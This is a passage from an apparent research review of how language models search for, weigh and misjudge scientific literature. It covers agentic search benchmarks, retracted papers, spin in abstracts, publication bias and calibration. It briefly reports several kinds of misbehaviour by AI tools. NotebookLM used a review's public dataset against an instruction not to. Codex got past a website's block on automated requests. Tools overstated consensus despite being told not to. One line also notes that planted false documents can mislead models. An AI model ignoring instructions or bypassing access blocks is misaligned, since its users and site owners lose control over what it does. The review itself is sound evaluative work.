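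All the judges were small models, and all the questions were general knowledge. Using the method for technical comparisons would require hundreds of comparisons with known outcomes, and new thresholds whenever the model or the kind of question changed. Two similar methods, Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, cover choices between two options, but they control agreement with human preferences instead of factual errors.

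The uncertainty score must also be related to accuracy. In SciPredict, the models' reported confidence did not indicate which predictions were reliable. If entropy were equally uninformative, no threshold would pick out a reliable group of forecasts, and the system would almost always abstain.

### Deciding what to search for next

A second search can use terms from the results of the first. The fine-tuning team's search for "LoRA" might return a survey that mentions "PETuning", and an agent could then search for that term and find the 2022 study that answers the question.

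Repeated searching helps agents find documents. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested this on BRIGHT, a set of questions whose relevant documents are hard to find by matching words. A single search ranked a relevant document first 8.4 per cent of the time. When agents could search again and open documents, a relevant document came first 43.5 per cent of the time with GPT-5-mini and 49.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents made four or five tool calls and used about 2.6 times as many tokens (52,300 against 20,400). The underlying search engine favoured speed over quality, so agents would probably improve less on the results of a better one.

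The gain was smaller in *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of academic paper search. The best single search found 21 per cent of the relevant papers in its top 100 results, and agents found 27 to 31 per cent.

Finding more papers does not guarantee better answers. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 103 expert-written tasks, such as identifying a paper from a vague description or filling in a paragraph's missing references. It included only tasks that people could not solve within ten minutes using a search engine. The table shows three models' overall scores (per cent) with and without search.

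| Model | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.1 | 46.5 |

Three agents built for long research tasks scored 36.9, 39.3 and 49.4, so Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary search beat two of them. The tasks closest to a technical comparison required a table of findings from many papers. The best agent, OpenAI Deep Research, filled in 30 per cent of the cells in these tables correctly.

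On the 39 tasks that involved scientific databases, search lowered GPT-5.1's score from 17.9 to 15.4 per cent and DeepSeek's from 20.5 to 17.9. Each model lost one task, so chance could explain the drops. According to Tang and colleagues, search can lower accuracy because models often guess an answer from memory and then search mainly to confirm it, and the results can strengthen a wrong guess.

Tang and colleagues report that systems that searched more often scored higher. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged fewer than two searches per question. But those systems used different models, which differ in much more than how often they search. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, varied only the number of searches allowed, giving six older models one, two, three or unlimited searches. On HotpotQA, the models averaged 56 per cent with one search,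 71 with two, and 75 with either three or no limit. Three of the six scored lower with no limit than with three searches.

The best number of papers to retrieve may be smaller for comparisons that no one has run yet, because no decisive paper exists for an agent to find. In EvalCast, repeated searching reduced GPT-5's error only slightly.

Agents can also fail after a successful search. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026), an agent had up to 30 rounds to identify one paper from a detailed question. It searched titles and abstracts from 3.16 million records, plus the full text of 7,703 papers. Half of those 7,703 papers were answers to questions in the wider benchmark. The researchers tried five sets of instructions on 540 questions.

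| Instruction | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Search with the whole question every time | 17.8% |
| Write short keyword queries | 24.6% |
| Write keyword queries, and look inside a paper before searching again | 24.6% |
| Split the question into parts and search for each | 25.6% |
| Keep revising the queries until the candidates settle | 22.6% |

Better queries raised accuracy by about 7 points. With keyword queries, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 of the 540 questions, but the agent looked inside it for only 191. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never looked inside it in 47 per cent of cases. Requiring the agent to read before searching again increased look-ups inside papers by 27 per cent, but most of them went to the wrong papers. The agent looked inside the right paper for 199 questions, up from 191. This version corrected 60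 wrong answers and made 60 correct ones wrong.

The instruction to keep revising queries was the most adaptive of the five, and it did slightly worse than plain keywords, with 53 answers corrected and 64 made wrong. By McNemar's test, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with four adaptive methods on 293 claims, each of which a system had to label as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. A claim such as "Method A scores higher than method B" can be labelled in the same way. The claims came from three fact-checking benchmarks. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 are based on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC is based on real claims checked against the web. A model with 9 billion weights both searched for evidence and judged the claims. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

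| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1.0–1.1 | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Search again if the model finds the evidence insufficient | 2.1–2.5 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Plan up to three questions, then search for each | 4.4–4.6 | 81.0 | 69.9 | 64.0 |
| Use each answer to write the next query | 7.9–9.8 | 67.0 | 51.6 | 45.0 |
| Agent that chooses its own search tools | 4.3–7.2 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 |

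No adaptive method beat a single search. The fourth did much worse, partly because it failed to finish on 58 claims. The AVeriTeC scores are little help in judging any of the methods, since a system that always answered "refuted" would score 66.

A single search was hard to improve on because the collections were small. The two Wikipedia collections held 46 and 52 passages, all chosen from the known evidence. Across the three benchmarks, one search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. Most of the remaining errors came later, when the judge misread the evidence or the system's own checks overturned its verdict.

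The researchers then repeated the test on full collections, including about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and no adaptive method recovered the loss. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss came from those that lacked enough evidence. A large collection nearly always contains something on the subject, which may have led the model to give a verdict when it should have declined.

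This is weak evidence against adaptive search in general, because the model was small and the test, with about 100 claims per benchmark, could detect only gains of roughly 8 to 12 claims. In a rerun of the large-collection test on a steadier computing set-up, the method that searches again when evidence is insufficient gained 1 to 4 points. An agent that chose its own tools showed no clear gain on 714 further claims.

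Further searches can also displace good evidence. The judge in this test could read at most eight passages, and the system chose them afresh after each search, so a new passage could push out one that the judge needed. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar problem on one question, where the agent's later queries led it to plausible but wrong evidence. Its answer scored 2.00, compared with 4.75 for the answer from a single search. On 18 other questions, out of 120 in total, the agent found the key document only after its first search, and its answers were better on average than those from a single search.

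One way to weigh these gains against the added searching is to lower the score for each extra round of search. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) multiplies answer quality by e^(−0.05(R − 1)), where R is the number of search rounds, so each extra round lowers the score by about 5 per cent. An answer that took four rounds must be about 16 per cent better than a one-round answer to get the same score. The right penalty depends on the decision. A laboratory choosing between two experiments that each take months could justify far more searching than this formula allows.

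### Deciding where to search

The sources a system searches limit what it can find, however good its queries are. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review covers 102 articles that use the phrase, of which 18 discuss the pattern in substance and 84 mention it in passing. With the complete list, the researchers could count the articles each AI tool missed.

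Five tools received the same prompt in July and August 2026. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the articles, ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, Gemini Deep Research found 16, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) found 15, and Claude's web interface found 7. Together, the five tools found 57. The researchers excluded a sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, for leakage because its search used the review's public dataset despite an instruction not to.

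The two coding agents run on the user's computer and can use its browser, so the researchers could test them with and without a university library login.

| Agent | Articles found without login | Articles found with login | From the publisher Wiley (62 in total), without and with login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 | 21 and 53 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 | 12 and 53 |

Library access nearly doubled the number of articles for Codex and multiplied it by five for Claude Code, reducing the gap between the two agents from 27 articles to 3. A comparison of AI models on the open web may therefore largely measure which websites they can access.

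Blocks on automated requests also limited what the agents could find. Articles from the American Meteorological Society are free to read a year after publication, but its website refused Claude Code's requests, and the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before login. Codex got through and found 8. Logging in also helped the agents past such blocks, so the test can't separate the effect of subscriptions from the effect of getting past them. The test also covers only one topic, with one run per tool.

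The type of index also affects what a search finds. Web of Science, a subscription index, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords and returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar searches full text and returned 183. An index like Web of Science would probably miss the paper that settles the fine-tuning team's question. Some older articles in the journal *Weather* are online only as scanned images, which no text search can match.

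Missing papers can easily change a verdict that depends on several studies. Codex found about 41 per cent of the articles without library access and 80 per cent with it. If a comparison depended on two trials, and the agent's chances of finding each were independent, it would find both about 17 per cent of the time without library access and 65 per cent with it. Important papers may be easier to find than those that mention a topic only in passing, but the tools found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles in the open search.

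Even agents built for scholarly search miss many of the important papers on a topic. *WisPaper* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that breaks a request into criteria and checks each candidate paper against them. On TaxoBench, this agent found 22.3 per cent of the papers that experts consider essential to a topic, and OpenAI's o3 found 20.9 per cent.

Tools that were given every article still misclassified many of them. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles and asked each to classify them as substantial or passing mentions. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but of the 84 passing mentions, Codex classified 66 as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. Yet every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched its source word for word, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101.

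This kind of error could badly distort a technical comparison. If one study finds that method A beats method B and ten later papers repeat the finding in their introductions, a model that treats those mentions as separate evidence would count one result eleven times. The three tools also wrote reviews of the whole collection, and all three overstated how much the articles agreed, although the prompt included an instruction not to claim a consensus that the sources did not show.

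### Reproducibility, coverage and currency

A closed corpus returns the same documents for the same query every time, so other researchers can repeat a test and trace an error to its source. Live search results change over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and compared the top three pages for each question. The overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, on a scale where 0.5 means that two of the three pages stayed the same.

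The verdicts changed less than the pages did. With the old thresholds and the new pages, the error rate stayed under every target. At the 20 per cent target, the share of HotpotQA cases with a verdict fell only from 74 to 72 per cent. Many web pages repeat the same general-knowledge fact, so one can replace another without harm. But the result of a technical comparison may appear in only one paper, so failing to retrieve that paper would matter much more.

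Searches for papers also give unstable results. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) compared the results of four AI tools over sixteen runs with a list built by librarians. Plain-language prompts often returned too few papers and overlapped little with the list. Precise queries that combined terms with "and" and "or" gave more usable records, but repeated runs still produced different sets, even though each record in a set could be correct. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online index of studies of such tools, reports the same instability for Elicit, which also found fewer of the relevant papers than completed systematic searches did.

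A fixed corpus keeps the evidence constant, but the model may still change its answer. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their single-search method twice on the small collections, with the model set to avoid random choices. The judge received identical input for all 293 claims and gave a different verdict on 20 of them. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each benchmark. But a user who asked the same question twice would have about a 7 per cent chance of getting a different verdict.

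Closed collections can also have gaps from the start. AVeriTeC provides an archive of web pages for each claim. Among the 99 claims for which human checkers had cited a web page, the archive contained every cited page for only 39. A test on such a collection is repeatable, but it can penalise a system for failing to find evidence that the collection doesn't contain.

The other weakness of a closed corpus is that it goes out of date. If a medical corpus had been built after the small stroke trial that favoured drug A but before the large trial that found no difference, a model searching it would keep recommending drug A. Its answer would be reproducible but out of date. A live search could find the large trial as soon as it appeared. Open search may favour new work, however, since the five tools in the Spanish plume test found 78 per cent of the articles published from 2020 onwards but only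 48 per cent of those from 1995 to 2019. A team that relied on open search could miss an older, better experiment.

A practical compromise is to search live, save every document and query with its date, and base the verdict on the saved set. *ForecastGym* works this way for forecasting questions. Another team could check the verdict against the same evidence, and a new search a year later would show whether later studies had changed the answer.

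## Misleading and one-sided literature

Even when a search finds the right papers, faults in those papers can mislead the model. Suppose the fine-tuning team compares methods A and B, which perform equally well. Four faults could lead a model to choose A.

| Fault | What it might look like | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A paper is false | A study reports faked or mistaken scores for A | The journal has retracted it, or other teams fail to repeat it |
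| A paper is true but oversold | The scores show no clear difference, but the abstract praises A | The numbers do not support the wording |
| The literature is one-sided | Every paper is accurate, but teams that saw A lose never published | Only by looking at the papers as a group |
| Papers contradict each other | One sound study favours A and another favours B | The search returns both |

Checking papers one at a time can catch a false or exaggerated paper but not a one-sided literature, because every paper in it passes the check.

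### A false document against a correct memory

A false paper does harm only if the model follows it over its own parametric knowledge. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often six leading models of the time did this, using more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each model answered first on its own and then with a document that contained the answer. The study also tested the models with altered answers in the documents, for example by multiplying a dose by a number between 0.1 and 10.

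The table gives percentages of the cases in which only one of the two sources was right. In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

| Model | Kept its own right answer against a false document | Adopted the false answer | Adopted a true document's answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
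| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly without documents and 94 per cent with true ones, so retrieval would help it until about 60 per cent of the documents were false. For a model that already knew 80 per cent of the answers, retrieval would stop helping at about 24 per cent, and for one that knew 95 per cent, at about 4 per cent. These estimates assume that false documents would mislead a more knowledgeable model as easily as they misled GPT-4o, which may not be true.

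Models were less likely to adopt false values when the values were implausible. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg, and the correct answer was 30. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched when the document gave 45. Most false results in technical papers are plausible, since a fabricated 2-point lead looks like a real one. Models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they assigned a higher probability to their own. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of switching fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

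Adding four more documents on the same subject also reduced the harm. The share of cases in which GPT-4o adopted the false answer fell from 58 to 38 per cent. However, accuracy with a true document also fell, from 94 to 92 per cent for GPT-4o and from 94 to 84 per cent for Claude Opus.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy that compared the probability the model gave its answer with and without the document, converted both to percentiles, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. On an even mix of true and false documents, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. The model adopted false answers about a third as often, but kept its own wrong answer four times as often. The published rates imply that the correction would lower accuracy if fewer than roughly a fifth of the conflicts came from false documents, so a team searching a reasonably sound literature would be better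 off without it.

All six models are now old. Newer ones may reject false documents more often, but the small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* and the Qwen models that Fischer and colleagues tested still relied too much on retrieved text.

### Papers that are false

A journal that retracts a paper withdraws it from the record, usually because of serious error or misconduct. Models seldom learn in training that a paper has been retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large training corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It estimates that the corpus contains about 12,200 of them, or one in three. For 115 papers in a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentions the retraction.

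Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. All the retractions happened months before the models' training data ended. The models described 82 to 88 per cent of the papers as not retracted, and all three were wrong about 125 papers. They often explained that the abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied only on the text they were given. They wrongly described other articles as retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers.

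Asking a model to look for flaws is a poor way to identify bad papers, because it may report flaws in nearly all of them. When Thelwall asked the same models whether full papers contained clear methodological errors, they answered yes for most articles in every journal, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97 per cent.

Chatbots also present retracted findings as sound. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026) describes asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on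 soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a study that its journal had retracted in April 2017, and did not mention the retraction.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. A tool succeeded on a paper only if it handled five requests correctly, ranging from an overview of the topic to the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 succeeded on eight papers and Claude on seven. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed to researchers, succeeded on none. The tools' topic overviews also included between 2 and 8 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on databases that update too slowly.

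Some models notice retractions part of the time. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on the retracted paper and flagged the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on the retracted paper and flagged the retraction in 32. The high rate of use is unsurprising because the questions pointed directly at the retracted papers, but roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the answers based on them gave no warning.

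The check that works best is to look up each paper's retraction status in a database, without relying on the model's judgement. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* examined a sample of 397 retracted papers and found that OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers, marked 392 of them as retracted. A retrieval system that looked up every paper there could remove almost all known retracted papers before the model read anything. None of these studies measured how much such a filter improves verdicts.

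Excluding retracted papers has limited benefit because journals retract so few. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 and found that journals later retracted 0.041 per cent of them. Far more findings are unreliable. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that do research, cites an attempt to repeat 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies that reproduced only 11 of them.

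Citations of retracted work also give little early warning that a paper will be retracted. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, the chance of later retraction rose nearly eightfold, from 0.035 to 0.27 per cent, when a paper cited one already retracted paper. But more than 99 per cent of such papers were never retracted, and 84 per cent of the papers that were later retracted had cited no retracted work.

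Chatbots can also invent papers themselves. In the test by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. Web search has largely replaced invented references with real identifiers attached to the wrong articles. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin and colleagues in which three recent models used web search to write 270 reviews on heart medicine, citing 8,050 references. Between 11.5 and 29.6 per cent of each model's references had problems. Of the errors, 77 per cent were mismatched identifiers and only 0.6 per cent were pure inventions. An automated check, in which a language model verifies each reference in steps, caught 60 of 62 faulty references in a test set of 270. The check verifies only the reference, so the cited finding may still be false.

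People can also plant false documents where a search will find them, which can mislead a model that treats retrieved text as true.

### True papers with oversold abstracts

Researchers call it spin when a paper's wording makes a result sound better than the data allow. *ClashEval* contains a mild example. Its abstract reports that models overrode their correct knowledge more than 60 per cent of the time, but the table above shows that this holds for only two of the six models. A system that retrieved only the abstract would overstate the problem for Claude Opus by a factor of about two.

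Spin is common in medicine. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it appears in about 60 per cent of abstracts for trials that found no significant effect on their main outcome. One abstract in the paper's data compares two treatments, A and B, for advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio, which is below 1 if the disease progresses more slowly on A, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the trial did not show a difference. Yet the abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B and that the results slightly favoured it. A model asked which treatment works better could easily choose A.

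Yun and colleagues tested 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 30 spun abstracts from cancer trials and on versions that experts had rewritten without the spin. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, it raised human experts' ratings by only 0.71 points.

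When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67 per cent of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97 per cent. But even the models that detected spin well gave spun abstracts higher ratings when the question was about the treatment. They apparently did not use this ability unless the prompt asked them to look for spin.

The researchers tried adding the question to the prompt or supplying the answer. The table shows the gap in ratings between spun and neutral abstracts.

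| What the prompt included | Gap in benefit rating |
|---|---|
| Only the question about benefit | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin | 2.59 |
| A correct label stating whether it did | 1.94 |
| An instruction to check for spin first, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |
| Human experts, for comparison | 0.71 |

Checking first removed about two thirds of the effect and worked better than a correct label, perhaps because the model had to find for itself where the wording did not match the numbers. The remedies were less reliable on a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. Correct labels reduced the gap there from 1.99 to 1.05, but the models' own labels did not reduce it, and checking first helped less than it had on the first set.

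More general instructions may not have the same effect. When Polzak and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for a step-by-step appraisal, it became less accurate. A prompt that names one specific fault may help more, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Spin also persists in summaries, which many retrieval systems pass to the model that gives the verdict. The 22 models wrote plain-language summaries of the cancer abstracts, and three other runs with strong spin detectors rated the benefit using only the summaries. The gap was between 2.47 and 4.32 points, similar to the gap for the abstracts. Summaries can also add overstatement, and Chauhan cites a study in which models' summaries overgeneralised scientific findings in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

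### One-sided literature

Suppose that 40 teams each compare a new method, A, with an old one, B, and that the two are equally good. Because of chance variation, about 20 teams will measure A ahead, and they write papers. The others, who saw no improvement over the old method, move on to something else. A model that searches the literature perfectly will find about 20 honest, competent papers, all favouring A.

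If the model treats these papers as a fair sample of all the experiments, the evidence looks overwhelming. If the methods are equal, the chance that all 20 teams would measure A ahead is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If A is better by enough for 90 per cent of teams to measure it ahead, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The papers therefore seem to favour the second possibility by about 127,000 to 1.

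But if only teams that saw A ahead publish, every published paper will favour A whether or not it is better. The probability of unanimity is 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the direction of the results provides no evidence. The number of papers would provide evidence if the number of teams were known, because 40 teams would produce about 36 papers if A were better and 20 if it were not, but the model has no information about how many teams tried.

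Combining the results in a meta-analysis does not help either. Suppose each team's measured difference has a standard error of 1 point. Among the teams that happened to see A ahead, the average lead is √(2/π), or about 0.8 points. Pooling 20 such papers gives a lead of about 0.8 with a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, which excludes zero. With 80 papers, the interval would be half as wide and still centred on about 0.8.

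The papers themselves contain one clue that results are missing. If A were really ahead by 0.8 points and every team published, about 21 per cent of teams, or about four in 20, would still measure B ahead by chance. The chance of none doing so is 0.79²⁰, less than 1 per cent. Twenty studies that all favour A, each too small to detect the effect reliably, are therefore unlikely to be the full record. A model could make this calculation only if it received the standard errors, which abstracts often omit.

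Real literature is rarely this extreme. If teams that see B ahead publish a tenth as often as the others, the language model finds about 20 papers for A and two for B, which still looks like decisive evidence for A. The step-function model, a standard statistical correction, estimates how likely a non-significant result is to be published relative to a significant one and adjusts the combined result. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) warns that researchers often treat a non-significant test for publication bias as evidence that there is none. It recommends estimating the size of the bias with an interval, because a wide interval shows that the bias could still be large.

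Chauhan describes how one-sided a field's literature is by its "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, if about 92 per cent appear successful and 36 per cent replicate, the gap is 0.56. Chauhan estimates gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Chauhan also calculates that an AI system which retrieves, writes and then evaluates its own output could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18. This is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), so it illustrates how biases might compound but is not a measurement.

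Retrieval can make the imbalance worse. Chauhan cites evidence that negative findings are less likely to appear in the titles, abstracts and keywords that literature searches examine. A search for "A outperforms B" would also match a paper making that claim more closely than one reporting no difference. A model may also favour whichever option has accumulated papers for longer. For example, abstracts shifted GPT-4.1's forecasts towards older ideas.

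More searching can't retrieve an experiment that nobody wrote up. The remedy has to come from records that include failures, such as trial registries, which list studies before their results are known. A model could search them for completed trials that never reported results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that failed experiments used to take more effort to find and read about than to repeat, and that language models have reversed this. Researchers haven't tested how a database of null results would change verdicts, but there is indirect evidence that it could help. The experiment records that greatly improved Claude's forecasts in the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues included changes that had made things worse.

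### Papers that contradict each other

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied what decides a model's answer when retrieved texts disagree. They used controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they collected paragraphs from websites on both sides and showed models one from each side, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. They tested five models, including LLaMA-2 Chat and GPT-4, and told them to use only the supplied text.

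Features that people associate with quality made little difference. The researchers had a language model edit paragraphs to add scientific references, supply more information or sound more objective, and compared these edits with a trivial one, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Most of the quality edits had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. In the unedited paragraphs, similarity to the question also predicted which side won, for every model except GPT-4.

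A model that favors text worded like the question would tend to rely on the wrong paper for a technical comparison. If one study's abstract includes the question "Does A beat B?" and a larger, better study reports the same comparison under another name, the model would tend to follow the first. Asking the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was would not have revealed the problem, because their ratings had little relation to what they chose.

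No one appears to have repeated the experiment with later models. GPT-4 depended less on similarity, which suggests that stronger models may differ, and the questions came from websites instead of scientific papers. The closest recent evidence is *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on biological experiments. On average, the models moved towards a hypothesis when a result supported it, away when a result refuted it, and little when the result was inconclusive, which is better than choosing by surface similarity.

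In tests of how drugs affect genes, all the models still gave too little weight to results for a different drug that works in the same way. The frontier models also gave too much weight to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant. In the fine-tuning team's case, the equivalent mistake would be to neglect a closely related method and rely on a general survey.

Showing conflicting sources together is sensible, but these results suggest that it is not enough, since the models in both studies saw the evidence side by side and still misjudged it. Igoe and colleagues found that the order of the evidence affected the models' conclusions, so asking with the sources in both orders would at least reveal when a verdict depends on position. The model can also decline to answer, though the models that Polzak and colleagues tested rarely admitted uncertainty. In written reviews, models tend to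 understate conflict, as the three tools did when they exaggerated the consensus among the 102 weather articles.

### What retrieved papers do to a model's confidence

There is only weak evidence that models become less confident when their sources are poor. In *ClashEval*, the probabilities that models gave to their answers were spread fairly evenly when they answered without a document, but seem to have bunched near certainty when they had one, so the researchers had to compare percentiles. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) varied the quality of evidence and found that the model's confidence did not properly reflect unreliable evidence, although such evidence still helped it answer correctly. Incomplete evidence raised confidence slightly, while irrelevant evidence lowered it on most measures. In *SciPredict*, expert background left the models' confidence unchanged.

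Igoe and colleagues examined models' confidence in more detail. Each test question states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one kind of cancer cell, and includes up to 16 results from related experiments. The model gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half the hypotheses are true.

Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74 per cent of the time. But their stated probabilities were systematically too low, so their Brier scores were not significantly better than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast. The models ranked hypotheses fairly well, which is what matters for choosing between two options, but their probabilities were nearly useless for deciding whether to trust the choice.

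The models also overreacted to individual results. The researchers compared how much each new result changed the odds a model gave a hypothesis with how much it should have changed them, based on how often such hypotheses turned out to be true. For example, if a result moves a model from even odds to 4 to 1, but hypotheses with such results are true only twice as often as they are false, the model should have moved to 2 to 1. So a model's confidence can be too low overall and still rise too sharply with each favourable paper.

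Training reduced both problems. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 32,000 examples from each of three areas of biology, rewarding accurate probabilities. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82 per cent of the time. When they left one area out of the training, the model's probabilities in that area stayed on roughly the right scale, but it became much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Telling the untrained models that half the hypotheses were true modestly improved their probabilities but made their rankings worse.

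Even a model that is well calibrated on single results can be misled by a one-sided literature. Suppose it treats each of 20 papers that favour method A as weak evidence and multiplies its odds that A is better by only 1.5. After all 20, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000. Each update looks cautious, but the total is wrong because the papers went through the same selection process before the model read them.
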